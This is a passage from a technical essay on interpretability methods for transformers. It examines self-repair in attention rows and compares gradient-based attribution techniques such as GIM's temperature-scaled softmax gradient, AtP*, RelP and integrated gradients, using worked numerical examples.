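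An earlier version of the paper had a more serious form of this problem because it selected cases by their outcome, highlighting the 5% with the strongest interactions. The current procedure selects cases before any scores are ablated.

Edin and colleagues varied the cutoff for agreement for Llama-3.2 1B, trying coefficients of variation of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 on FEVER, a fact-verification dataset, and HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset. Looser cutoffs included more rows, and the additional rows had less self-repair. They conclude that the choice of cutoff does not alter their findings. This is fair regarding the existence of the effect, but the trend also suggests that the average interaction over all important rows would be smaller than the plotted average.

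Llama-3.2 1B has 16 layers with 32 heads each, and the FEVER inputs average 336 tokens, so a typical input produces about 172,000 attention rows. Even 1,200 qualifying rows would be only 0.7% of these. This percentage may understate their importance, since a small share of rows could have most of the influence on a prediction. But the importance filter is looser than "top 1%" suggests. A row in a 336-token input has about 168 weights on average, so the top 1% of weights includes more than one weight per row on average.

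Input length may also explain much of the spread between 65 and 1,200. The paper's datasets range from Twitter posts averaging 78 tokens to question-answering passages averaging 1,184, a factor of about 15, and longer inputs have proportionally more rows. A higher count therefore may not mean that one model is more redundant than another.

Edin and colleagues attribute the large number of points in their Qwen plots to these models' very large gradients. But neither a percentile cutoff nor a coefficient of variation depends on the overall scale of the gradients, so under the procedure they describe, multiplying every gradient by a hundred would leave the selection unchanged. The remark may be left over from an earlier procedure, but the discrepancy is another reason not to compare counts across models.

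The coefficient of variation is also flawed because it depends on the average level of the value gradients, which has no bearing on the effects of changing attention scores. Suppose two positions have value gradients of 1 and 0. They are not interchangeable, and their coefficient of variation is 1. Adding the same vector to every value vector in the row can raise the gradients to 11 and 10. Every change to the scores still has the same effect, because the weights sum to one and the added vector always contributes the same amount. But the coefficient of variation drops to about 0.05, so the pair now passes the test for redundancy. The added vector also inflates $g_j s_j$, which makes the row's scores look more important than they are.

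This could happen in practice, since some models, including Qwen-2.5, add a learned bias to every value vector. A safer test would compare the differences among the significant positions with their distance from the other positions in the row. It would also use the absolute value of the mean value gradient, because a negative mean makes the coefficient as written negative, and therefore below 0.1, however much the gradients vary.

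### Self-repair before the attention-score experiments

Researchers had known for some years that language models can compensate for damage. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, trace the discovery to Wang and colleagues, who studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small and found backup heads that take over from the name-movers, the heads that copy names.

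McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found something similar on a larger scale in *The Hydra Effect*. When they ablated one attention layer during factual recall, another layer compensated, which they called the Hydra effect. They were surprised to find it in models trained without dropout. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, so it would have been an obvious explanation for the compensation.

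Some of the compensation in GPT-2 Small comes from heads that normally suppress the answer. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) ablated the three main name-mover heads and measured how much the contribution of each later component changed. Two of these "negative" heads accounted for 39% of the total self-repair. They normally push down the name that earlier heads predict, so they had less to suppress once the name-movers were ablated.

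These studies used narrow tasks or ablated entire layers. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated individual heads on ordinary training text, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They then compared the resulting change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct effect, the amount that its output adds to that logit without passing through any later component:

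$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3. This self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, across several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated and did better without the head. For some heads with substantial direct effects, the direct effect had no clear relation to the actual change in the logit.

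This variability is a reason to be wary of effects calculated without rerunning the model, but it is not a direct test of fixed value gradients. A direct effect excludes later layers altogether, whereas a value gradient includes their response to a very small change. It misses any response that occurs only after a large one.

Part of the repair came from layer normalisation, which rescales each position's vector before the model computes its logits. Rushing and Nanda put this part at possibly 30%. If $S$ is the scaling factor that the model divides by before the ablation and $S'$ is the factor afterwards, the logit changes by

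$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so $S'$ is smaller than $S$ and the model amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the correct logit is 10, the ablated head contributed 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head lowers the logit by 0.51, but amplifying the original logit adds 0.20, so the logit falls by only 0.31. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the ratio was above 1 about 91% of the time. With the head's output replaced by zeros, the ratio was above 1 every time.

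Of these mechanisms, layer normalisation is the most similar to softmax redistribution. Both are built into the architecture, and neither depends on another component detecting that something is missing. Layer normalisation amplifies all the remaining content, whether or not it resembles what was removed. The softmax also scales up all the remaining weights, but the output is preserved only if the positions that now dominate carry similar content.

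Backup heads are less closely related to redundancy within an attention row. They are in other parts of the model and respond to an ablation by changing their own outputs. In a redundant row, the position that takes over was already receiving attention and contributing to the answer.

The experiments also intervene at different places. Replacing a head's output leaves that head's softmax unchanged, because the replacement happens after the head has applied its attention weights. The older studies therefore could not have detected redistribution within the head they ablated. Their results support the general claim that separate ablations can understate importance, but not the specific mechanism that Edin and colleagues describe.

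### Joint ablation of whole heads in 2026

No one appears to have independently replicated the attention-score comparison. A good replication would rerun the model with the altered scores and include important rows chosen at random as well as rows chosen for their redundancy. The closest recent experiment, in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), reruns the model but ablates whole heads. It revisits indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small and measures the logit difference between the correct and competing names, which is 2.57 before ablation.

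Ablating the three main name-mover heads lowered the difference by only 0.28, while the combined direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name-movers and held the backups at their original outputs, the difference fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups had been compensating for some of the loss. Ablating all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the eleven separate effects. This excess is an empirical result, because no formula guarantees that the joint effect of several heads will exceed the sum.

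Gong and colleagues look for unidentified backup heads by measuring each head's ablation effect in the intact model and again after removing the name-movers, then ranking heads by how much the effect grows. This growth includes every interaction between the head and the removed set, not only the pairwise ones. The ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for chance.

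They also prove that some backups are impossible to find without such an intervention. In their example, the output depends on $q + (1-q)b$, where $q$ is 1 while the main components work and 0 after their removal, and $b$ is the backup's activation. While $q$ is 1, changing $b$ does not affect the output, so the derivative with respect to $b$ is zero, just as it would be for an irrelevant component. Redundant attention positions are easier to find because their weights and value gradients are visible in the intact model, so Edin and colleagues could search for them with a single forward and backward pass.

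Layer normalisation does not explain the result for backup heads. When Gong and colleagues froze the normalisation factors at their original values, the known backups kept about 80% of the growth in their ablation effects. The growth in other heads shrank enough to improve the ranking from 94% to 98%. The evidence is weaker beyond this well-studied circuit. The growth score agreed with separately measured repair in eleven of twelve further tests, which covered four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

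## Estimating joint effects by changing the backward pass

Ablating components together reveals redundancy, but the experimenter has to choose which components to combine, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of components. GIM is instead designed to include the joint effect in the gradient. It changes only the backpropagation rules, so the model's forward pass and predictions stay the same.

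### The algorithm

GIM can supply the gradient for any method that multiplies gradients by changes in activations. Edin and colleagues combine it with edge attribution patching in four steps:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store each component's output $\tilde u_i$.
2. Run the model on the original prompt. Store each output $u_i$ and the factor $\sigma$ by which each layer normalisation divides its input, and compute $z$.
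3. Work backwards from the last layer to the first, with three changes to the usual derivatives. At each attention softmax, recompute the attention weights at temperature 2 and use them to calculate the derivatives. At each layer normalisation, divide the gradient by the stored $\sigma$ and ignore the fact that $\sigma$ depends on the input. At each product of two activations, divide the gradient by 2.
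4. Calculate the importance of each edge as $(u_i - \tilde u_i)\cdot \partial z/\partial h_j$, the same formula as before, with the modified gradient in place of the true one.

The change to the softmax is called TSG, and the other two changes are called layernorm freeze and gradient normalisation. The procedure still takes two forward passes and one backward pass, so it uses about as much compute as ordinary edge attribution patching.

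### Flattening the softmax

A temperature $T$ divides every score before the softmax. Raising it makes the attention weights more equal:

$$s'_j = \frac{e^{a_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{a_k/T}} = \frac{s_j^{1/T}}{\sum_k s_k^{1/T}}.$$

At a temperature of 2, this amounts to taking the square root of each weight and rescaling the results to sum to one. TSG then puts the flattened weights into the usual formula for the score gradient:

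$$\text{TSG}_j = s'_j\,(g_j - \bar g'), \qquad \bar g' = \sum_k s'_k g_k .$$

For the head with weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 and value gradients of 1, 1 and 0, the square roots of the weights are 0.704, 0.704 and 0.1. Rescaled to sum to 1, they become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066. The score gradient of each redundant position rises from 0.005 to $0.467 \times 0.066 = 0.031$.

The pairwise form of the gradient explains the increase. The two redundant positions contribute $s'_1 s'_2 (g_1 - g_2)$ to each other's gradients, which is zero at any temperature because $g_1 = g_2$. Their gradients therefore come entirely from comparing each of them with the third position, and flattening gives that position more weight. Edin and colleagues explain this through Proposition 3.1, since flattening lifts more positions above the threshold $\epsilon$ and the value gradients in a larger set are less likely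 to all agree.

We can also see TSG as an ordinary gradient taken at different attention scores. A temperature of 2 halves the differences between scores, which in this head produces the same weights as lowering both top scores by 1.95. TSG therefore gives the gradient partway through a joint perturbation, where the third position has enough attention weight to matter.

If we lower both scores by 6, TSG predicts that the output will fall by 0.372. The true fall is 0.793, so TSG predicts less than half of it, but this is much closer than the ordinary estimate of 0.059. An exact prediction would need the average gradient over the whole change, which is 0.066 for each score.

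The description of TSG doesn't specify whether the gradient includes the factor of $1/T$ that comes from differentiating $\text{softmax}(a/T)$ with respect to $a$. Including it would reduce the 0.031 to 0.015. PyHealth, an open-source library for healthcare models, omits this factor in its own implementation of GIM. Its developers note in the code that this matches the implementation by Edin and colleagues.

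The factor would affect comparisons between paths but not within a row. Without it, a path through the scores of three successive attention layers would get eight times as much attribution.

### Why TSG is a heuristic

Edin and colleagues chose a temperature of 2 by trying several values on Gemma-2 2B with two datasets, not by deriving it from the joint effect. A derived correction would depend on which scores change and by how much, but TSG gives each score one gradient regardless. If we lower both top scores by only 0.1, the ordinary estimate is nearly right, but the TSG estimate is six times too large.

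TSG also greatly overstates the effects of changing scores separately. Lowering just one of the redundant scores by 6 reduces the output by 0.0098, but TSG estimates a reduction of 0.186. This is partly intentional, since the method aims to give each score a share of the joint effect. However, we can't use the estimate to predict the effect of patching that score alone.

TSG increases gradients wherever the softmax is nearly flat at the current scores, whether or not several positions are redundant. In the earlier head with a single significant position, whose weight is 0.99, TSG raises that position's score gradient from 0.0099 to 0.083. The increase helps if the score changes a lot, because the ordinary gradient underestimates the effect of a large change here too. But if the score falls by only 1, the TSG estimate is five times too large.

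A more awkward problem is that TSG depends on how the remaining attention is divided. Suppose we replace the third position in the redundant head with a thousand positions, each with a weight of 0.00001 and a value gradient of 0. Together they still receive 1% of the attention, and lowering the top two scores by 6 each still reduces the output by 0.793. But taking square roots increases the share of small weights, so the thousand positions now receive 69% of the flattened attention. The TSG gradient for each top score rises to 0.107, and the predicted joint fall is 1.28, which is more than the original output of 0.99.

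Flattening can also shrink a gradient that needed little correction. In the earlier example with two useful positions at 0.05 each and a thousand others sharing 0.9, the ordinary gradient for each useful score is 0.045, and TSG reduces it to 0.007. If we lower both useful scores by 1, the output falls by 0.061, while the ordinary estimate is 0.090 and the TSG estimate is 0.014. If we lower them by 6 instead, the TSG estimate is closer because the ordinary estimate is far too large. Both of these errors are most likely in long prompts, which have many positions with small weights.

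Flattening the attention weights can even change the gradient's sign. With weights of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 and value gradients of 0, 0.05 and 1, raising the second score by any amount increases the output, because its value gradient is higher than the weighted average of the other two. Flattening gives the third position enough weight to raise that average above 0.05, so the gradient for the second score changes from 0.003 to −0.008.

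Some limits of the ordinary gradient remain. The TSG gradients in a row still sum to zero, and in the three-position head the third score's gradient is still the largest in magnitude, at −0.062. Flattening multiplies all three gradients by 6.3, which makes them larger relative to those of other heads but does not reorder them. If the third position's weight is exactly zero, as it is for a masked position, its square root is also zero, so the gradients of the redundant scores stay at zero.

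### Comparison with joint ablations

Edin and colleagues tested TSG on the rows they had selected for redundancy. They plotted the effect of ablating the two largest scores together against the ordinary gradients, the TSG gradients and the sum of the separate ablation effects. They report that TSG approximates the joint effect best, for three scores as well as two. However, they show this only in scatter plots, with no correlation or average error, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

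A simple calculation shows why TSG should do better on such rows. Let two positions have equal weights and value gradients of 1, and let a third position with a value gradient of 0 receive the rest of the attention:

| Weight on the third position | Fall in output when both scores are removed | Sum of the two ordinary gradients | Sum of the two TSG gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
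| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.062 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0070 |

The joint effect grows as the third position loses weight, but both gradients shrink, the ordinary one by a factor of 2,400 and TSG by a factor of 33. For small leftover weights $r$, the ordinary gradient is proportional to $r$ and TSG to $\sqrt r$, so TSG shrinks more slowly but still approaches zero.

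The selection of rows also favours TSG. The ordinary gradient is too small in these rows by construction, so any method that enlarges gradients has an advantage. TSG could be too large in important rows where value gradients disagree, or where many positions have small weights.

If we know which two scores to remove, we can calculate this measure of joint effect exactly with a single division, whereas TSG only approximates it. With the value gradients held fixed, as in these ablations, the fall from removing both scores is the sum of their ordinary gradients divided by $1 - s_1 - s_2$. In the third row of the table, this is $0.0099/0.01 = 0.99$. TSG offers a gradient that we can propagate through the whole model without choosing groups of scores in advance.

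Edin and colleagues say they can't establish that correcting self-repair is why TSG improves attributions, since changing the temperature also affects backpropagation in other ways. The example with a single dominant position shows one of these other effects.

### Freezing layer normalisation

Layer normalisation causes a similar problem, and here the remedy has a clearer interpretation. Many current models divide each position's vector $x$, with $n$ entries, by its root mean square $\sigma$. (Older designs also subtract the mean first.) The derivative of the normalised vector $y = x/\sigma$ is

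$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(\delta_{ij} - \frac{y_i y_j}{n}\right),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The second term is there because changing $x_j$ also changes $\sigma$. Layernorm freeze drops this term and keeps only the division by $\sigma$.

Suppose two components each add 1.5 to the residual stream in the direction of the correct answer, and no other component writes anything. For simpler arithmetic, let the normalisation divide the vector by its length, 3, so that the output is 1. Removing either component halves the vector, but the normalisation scales it back to 1, so only removing both changes the output. The ordinary gradient is zero for each component. If the backward pass treats the length as a constant, each component's attribution is $1.5/3 = 0.5$, and the two attributions add up to the output.

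Ali, Schnake and colleagues introduced this rule in *XAI for Transformers* (2022) for a related reason. They studied attributions that multiply each input by its gradient, and wanted the total to stay the same from one layer to the next, a property called conservation. They proved that ordinary gradients multiply the total at a layer normalisation by $\epsilon/(\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x])$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, not the threshold in Proposition 3.1. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, only 0.001% of the attribution remains.

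Freezing the normalisation also gives inexact estimates of joint effects. Suppose the vector is (3, 4), of length 5, and the output is the first normalised entry, 0.6. Removing the first entry reduces the output by 0.6, as the frozen gradient predicts. Removing the second raises the output to 1, because the vector's length falls to 3, but the frozen gradient assigns that entry no effect. The rule therefore ignores the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda identified as a source of self-repair, even when a researcher wants to study it.

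### Dividing gradients at products

The attention score is a product of a query and a key, and gradients count such products twice. In an example from Edin and colleagues, the product falls by 180, but the gradient estimate is a fall of 360. This happens, for instance, if the query is 10, the key is 18, and an ablation sets both to zero. The gradient with respect to the query is 18, so the query contributes $10 \times 18 = 180$ to the estimate. The gradient with respect to the key is 10, so the key contributes another $18 \times 10 = 180$, which makes the total twice the product's original value.

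Gradient normalisation divides both gradients by 2, which makes the prediction correct. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) had introduced the general rule in *AttnLRP*, which divides the gradient by $N$ at a product of $N$ variables. They justified it with Shapley values, which divide a joint outcome among contributors by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could be added. When both factors start from zero, neither produces anything without the other, so each gets half of the product.

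The trouble is that a component may contribute to the query and the key in different proportions. The table uses the same product of 180:

| Share of the query removed | Share of the key removed | True fall | Gradient estimate | Halved estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 180 | 360 | 180 |
| 100% | 0% | 180 | 180 | 90 |
| 50% | 50% | 135 | 180 | 90 |
| 10% | 10% | 34.2 | 36 | 18 |

Halving is correct only in the first row. If a component feeds only the query, the ordinary gradient is exact, and halving it introduces a factor-of-two error. The same is approximately true when a component contributes a little to both the query and the key, which may be the usual case in a large model, where many components write to the same residual stream. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by 2 everywhere is an oversimplification.

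The general identity behind the rule shows what it assumes. If the query changes from $q$ to $q'$ and the key from $k$ to $k'$, then

$$qk - q'k' = (q-q')\,\frac{k+k'}{2} + (k-k')\,\frac{q+q'}{2}.$$

The correct multiplier for the query's change is the average of the two keys, $k$ and $k'$. Gradient normalisation uses $k/2$, which equals that average only if $k'$ is zero. When a patch replaces one prompt with a similar one, the key may go from 18 to 17. The correct multiplier would then be 17.5, but gradient normalisation uses 9. Edge attribution patching already runs the model on both prompts, so it has the numbers needed for a better average.

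The signal to a value vector passes through one product, that of weights and values, so GIM halves it. The signal to a query or key also passes through the query–key product, so GIM divides it by four. The software package that Edin and colleagues released defaults to the same multipliers, 0.5 for values and 0.25 for queries and keys. In the three-position head, TSG increases the signal to the queries and keys by a factor of 6.3, and the divisions reduce this to about 1.6. In a head whose weights are already equal, flattening changes nothing, so GIM only divides the signal to the queries and keys by four.

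GIM applies the same division inside gated MLPs, where the model multiplies one set of activations by another that acts as a gate.

### How earlier rules treated queries and keys

Two of GIM's three changes come from a family of methods called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). These methods distribute the model's output backwards through the layers, giving each component a share called its relevance. We can implement many LRP rules by changing a few derivatives and then multiplying each activation by the modified gradient.

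Ali and colleagues' method, which Edin and colleagues call TransformerLRP, freezes layer normalisation and treats the attention weights as constants. Ali and colleagues found that attention heads also break conservation, because the scores and the content they select both depend on the input and tend to vary together. Holding the weights constant makes the head a fixed linear mixture of its values, which restores conservation. Ali and colleagues note that the query side then has zero relevance. The keys also have zero relevance, because they act only through the weights.

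This removes attention self-repair from the calculation, but it also leaves out every effect that passes through the attention scores. Suppose an early component marks where a name is, and a later head uses the mark to find that name. If the mark affects only the later head's keys, TransformerLRP assigns the early component no attribution for the head's output. This can be acceptable when we want to know which words supplied the content of an answer, but it is a serious omission when we are looking for the circuit that retrieved the content.

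AttnLRP, from 2024, restores the missing signal. As *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) explains, it passes relevance from the attention weights back to the scores, and from there to the queries and keys. In the notation used here, its softmax rule is

$$R(a_j) = a_j\, s_j\,(g_j - \bar g).$$

This is the score multiplied by its ordinary gradient. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the rule by applying the chain rule to the softmax. AttnLRP's dedicated softmax rule therefore still gives redundant positions relevance close to zero, and the divisions at the two products reduce it further.

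We can compare the methods by the multipliers they apply to small changes at the first position of the three-position head. The second column gives the multiplier for a change in the score that comes through the query or key, and the third gives the multiplier for a change in the value:

| Method | Through the query or key | Through the value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 0.0050 | 0.495 | 0.010 |
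| TransformerLRP | 0 | 0.495 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 0.0012 | 0.248 | 0.005 |
| GIM | 0.0077 | 0.248 | 0.031 |

The GIM figures follow the PyHealth implementation, which uses the flattened weights only for the softmax derivative and the original weights for the signal to the values. Of the four methods, GIM gives the most credit to the components that determine where this head attends, relative to those that supply what it copies. The ratio of the first kind of credit to the second is half as large under AttnLRP as under the ordinary gradient.

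*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) proposes relevance patching (RelP) as a replacement for attribution patching. Unlike the earlier GIM, which changes the softmax derivative, RelP returns to treating attention weights as constants. It also freezes the normalisation factor and halves gradients at multiplicative gates. Smooth activation functions such as GELU multiply an input by a factor that depends on that input, and RelP treats this factor as a constant too.

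Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with exact activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect object identification prompts, with the names swapped within each pair. RelP agreed better with the exact effects across eight models, especially for the residual stream and MLP outputs. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

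This result is striking for a method that discards every signal through queries and keys, but TSG addresses a different problem. The experiment patched activations in the residual stream and the outputs of attention layers and MLPs. It did not patch attention scores or test what happens when redundant scores change together. A method like this can predict the separate effects of MLPs very well and still assign zero importance to a component that acts only through its influence on attention scores.

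*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses the constant-weight rule. It scores components with a version of RelP that holds the attention pattern and the normalisation scale constant and halves the gradients in gated MLPs. Circuits found this way can include an attention head because of the information it copies, but the scores leave out how earlier components make that head attend to the right position.

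## Recomputing the softmax or integrating along a path

TSG gives each score one gradient, no matter how far the score moves. Running the model on both prompts shows how far each score moves. AtP*, a 2024 refinement of attribution patching (AtP), uses this information to calculate the new attention weights exactly, and relies on gradients only for what comes after the softmax. Integrated gradients goes from one state to the other in small steps and averages the gradients along the way. Both methods can handle large changes, but they detect redundancy only when they move the redundant scores together.

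### AtP*

Kramár and colleagues developed AtP* after finding that ordinary AtP missed many important queries and keys in the Pythia language models. Many of the missed ones changed the attention weights substantially, which suggested that the softmax was flat where AtP took the gradient but not over the whole change. AtP* therefore recalculates the attention weights with the patched query or key. If $s_k^{\text{new}}$ are the new weights, the estimate is

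$$\hat\Delta = \sum_k (s_k^{\text{new}} - s_k)\, g_k ,$$

with the value gradients $g_k$ taken from the original run.

The earlier head has a single dominant position with a weight of 0.99. Lowering that position's score by 6 reduces the output by 0.793. AtP* gives this reduction exactly, while the ordinary gradient estimate is 0.059.

Applying the correction to every query and key in the model also takes less compute than two forward passes. For queries, it combines the stored queries from one run with the stored keys from the other, which takes about as much compute as attention does in a single forward pass. Correcting each key separately would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length, but Kramár and colleagues found a shortcut that reduces this to the square.

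AtP* still treats everything after the attention weights as linear, which is why Zhang and Wang count it among the methods that correct only local curvature. In the earlier example where two value vectors partly cancel, lowering the first score by 6 raises the output by 0.466, but AtP* predicts a fall of 0.0098 because it keeps the original value gradients.

The correction also applies only to the queries and keys themselves. The estimate for an MLP in an earlier layer that helps determine a key still uses an ordinary gradient through the softmax. Kramár and colleagues describe an extension that recomputes the softmax for each connection into a query or key. For a 100-token prompt, scoring those connections this way would take about 50 times as much compute.

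### Query patches and key patches

A query patch replaces $q$ with $q'$ and changes every score in the row:

$$\Delta a_j = \frac{(q'-q)\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} .$$

Consider again the head with weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 and value gradients of 1, 1 and 0. If a new query lowers the first two scores by 6, the recomputed weights are 0.0985, 0.0985 and 0.803. AtP* then predicts a fall of 0.793, which is the exact joint effect. We don't have to know in advance which positions are redundant. If they have similar keys, the new query will change their scores by similar amounts.

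A key belongs to one position, so patching it changes only one score in each row. AtP* adds up the estimates for all the rows that can attend to that position. Within a row, the other weights grow or shrink by a common factor, which simplifies the estimate to

$$\hat\Delta_j = \frac{s_j^{\text{new}} - s_j}{1-s_j}\,(g_j - \bar g).$$

The ordinary estimate is $\delta_j s_j (g_j - \bar g)$, where $\delta_j$ is the change in the score. AtP* replaces $\delta_j s_j$ with a multiplier that is accurate for large changes, but it keeps the factor $g_j - \bar g$, which is only 0.01 for each redundant position. If the first score is lowered by 6, the AtP* estimate is a fall of 0.0098. This is exact for patching one key, but it is about an eightieth of the joint effect. The ordinary estimate for that score was 0.030, so the correction here makes the redundant position look even less important.

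Whether AtP* reveals redundancy therefore depends on how the two prompts differ. If they differ in the words a head attends to but the query stays nearly the same, the evidence is in the keys, and AtP* changes those one at a time. Changing all the keys together and recomputing the row once would capture their joint effect but would not give a separate estimate for each key.

### The claim that AtP* ignores normalisation

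AtP* accounts for normalisation in the softmax. Its query correction uses complete rows of recomputed attention weights, which sum to one. Its algorithm for keys subtracts the attention-weighted average of the value gradients from each gradient, and this subtraction is the normalisation contribution. The AtP* paper therefore contradicts a 2025 version of the GIM paper, in which Edin and colleagues write that AtP* "ignores the normalization contribution" in the softmax.

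In the example, a method that ignored normalisation would multiply the change in the first position's weight by its value gradient, giving a fall of 0.493 instead of 0.0098. Its estimates for the two redundant positions would both be large and would add up to 0.985. AtP* misses the redundancy because it includes normalisation correctly while changing only one key.

Edin and colleagues compared GIM with AtP*, but implemented only the softmax correction from AtP*. If their code followed their description and left out normalisation, they tested a different method from the one Kramár and colleagues proposed.

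### What the original tests measured

Kramár and colleagues tested AtP* on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. For each method, they ranked the model's components by estimated effect, then patched them in that order to measure the true effects. They counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest true effects. This measure reflects how researchers use such estimates in practice, since patching reveals that a component was overrated, but researchers may never patch one that was badly underrated.

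AtP* generally needed less compute to find the important components than AtP and several alternatives based on patching did. For attention components in the 12-billion-parameter model, on a pair of prompts about countries and their cities, most of the reduction in missed components came from recomputing the softmax. But the true effects were measured by patching components one at a time, so finding redundant keys could not improve a method's score. Kramár and colleagues also evaluated only the rankings, not how close the estimates were to the true effects.

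They offer a check for components that AtP* has missed, based on patching random subsets of the remaining ones. For each component, the check compares the average effect of subsets that include it with the average effect of subsets that don't. If each subset includes every component with probability $p$ and all interactions are pairwise, the expected result is

$$\Delta_i + p \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{Int}_{ij}.$$

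For redundant components, the second term is the joint effect that the gradient misses, though Kramár and colleagues treat it as a bias. They used probabilities of 0.01 and 0.03, so the check captures very little of it. If the two redundant scores were components in such a test, with no other interactions, a probability of 0.03 would raise the estimated effect of each from 0.0098 to 0.033. Both would appear in the same subset less than once in a thousand draws. Higher probabilities would include more of the interaction, but Kramár and colleagues found that they worked less well for identifying large separate effects.

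### Gradient dropout

The second correction in AtP* deals with direct and indirect effects that cancel. Suppose a component's direct effect is 1.0 and its indirect effect, through later layers, is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

Gradient dropout, or GradDrop, breaks up the cancellation. For a model with $L$ layers, it calculates $L$ estimates, each time setting the gradient through one layer's contribution to zero, and then averages their absolute values:

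$$\hat c_i = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left|\hat\Delta_i^{(\ell)}\right| .$$

The divisor is $L-1$ because blocking the component's own layer removes its direct effect. In a 12-layer model, suppose the indirect effect passes through one later layer. Blocking that layer gives 1.0, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The result is $1.1/11 = 0.1$, which happens to be correct. With 36 layers, the same calculation gives 0.038. GradDrop can therefore move a component up the ranking, but it doesn't reliably estimate the component's effect.

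Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons in Pythia-12B whose effects AtP had badly underestimated and GradDrop recovered. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as we would expect if a large indirect effect had cancelled most of it. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation was the cause, its effects along different indirect paths must have cancelled each other.

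GradDrop requires one backward pass per layer, although reusing intermediate results roughly halves the computation. GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because cancellation on one prompt often doesn't recur on another. In 2024, Kramár and colleagues recommended the full AtP* for a single pair of prompts. For many pairs, they recommended only the softmax correction for attention components and ordinary AtP for neurons.

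Blocking a later layer can also remove that layer's compensation for a missing component, so GradDrop may help with self-repair between layers. It helps little with redundancy within an attention row. If two positions have the same value vector, their value gradients remain equal whichever layer we block, so their score gradients still cancel.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017 to attribute a model's prediction to its input features. Applied to attention scores, the method moves them in a straight line from $a$ to $a+\delta$ and averages the gradient along the way:

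$$\mathrm{IG}_j = \delta_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}(a + t\delta)\, dt .$$

At each point on the line, the output changes at the rate $\sum_j \delta_j\, \partial z/\partial a_j$. Integrating this rate gives the total change, so the attributions must satisfy

$$\sum_j \mathrm{IG}_j = z(a+\delta) - z(a).$$

This property, called completeness, holds even when the softmax is flat at the start of the path. A path that lowers both redundant scores by 6 passes through states where the third position has substantial weight and the gradients are large. The attributions add up to the exact fall of 0.793, and each score gets half, 0.3965. This equals the effect of lowering that score alone, 0.0098, plus half of the interaction.

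The equal split comes from the symmetry of the example and the straight path. If we lower the first score fully before changing the second, the first gets 0.0098 and the second gets 0.783. The total is the same because completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but not how an interaction is divided between them. If we lower only the first score, its attribution is again 0.0098 and includes none of the interaction. Integrated gradients can therefore give a score's separate effect or its share of a joint effect, depending on which scores we lower.

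In practice, we replace the integral with a finite number of steps. For the redundant head, the table compares a five-step estimate with two that require less computation. The five points are equally spaced and include the original state but not the final one.

| Both scores lowered by | True fall | Gradient at the start only | Average of the gradients at the two ends | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
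| 6 | 0.793 | 0.059 | 0.504 | 0.691 |
| 12 | 0.989 | 0.119 | 0.063 | 1.004 |

Averaging the gradients at the two ends recovers much of the smaller change, because the softmax is no longer flat when the scores have fallen by 6. It fails for the larger change, because the softmax is flat at both ends and changes only in between.

### What moves along the path

The narrowest useful path changes one head's scores while holding its values and the rest of the layer fixed. It captures every interaction within a row, but not redundancy between that head and another in the same layer. The path must change the scores or the query to capture interactions within a row. The head's output is computed after its softmax, so changing the output can alter scores only in later layers.

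Marks and colleagues (2024) used a path of this second kind in their work on circuits of learned features. They interpolated activations one part of a layer at a time, such as all the attention heads in a layer together, so the cost grows with the depth of the model. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, avoided this cost by blending only the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. The model then computes everything else from the blended input as usual. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), scores the edge from component $i$ to component $j$ as

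$$I_{ij} = (u_i - \tilde u_i)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial z}{\partial h_j}\bigg|_{\tilde x + \frac{k}{m}(x-\tilde x)} ,$$

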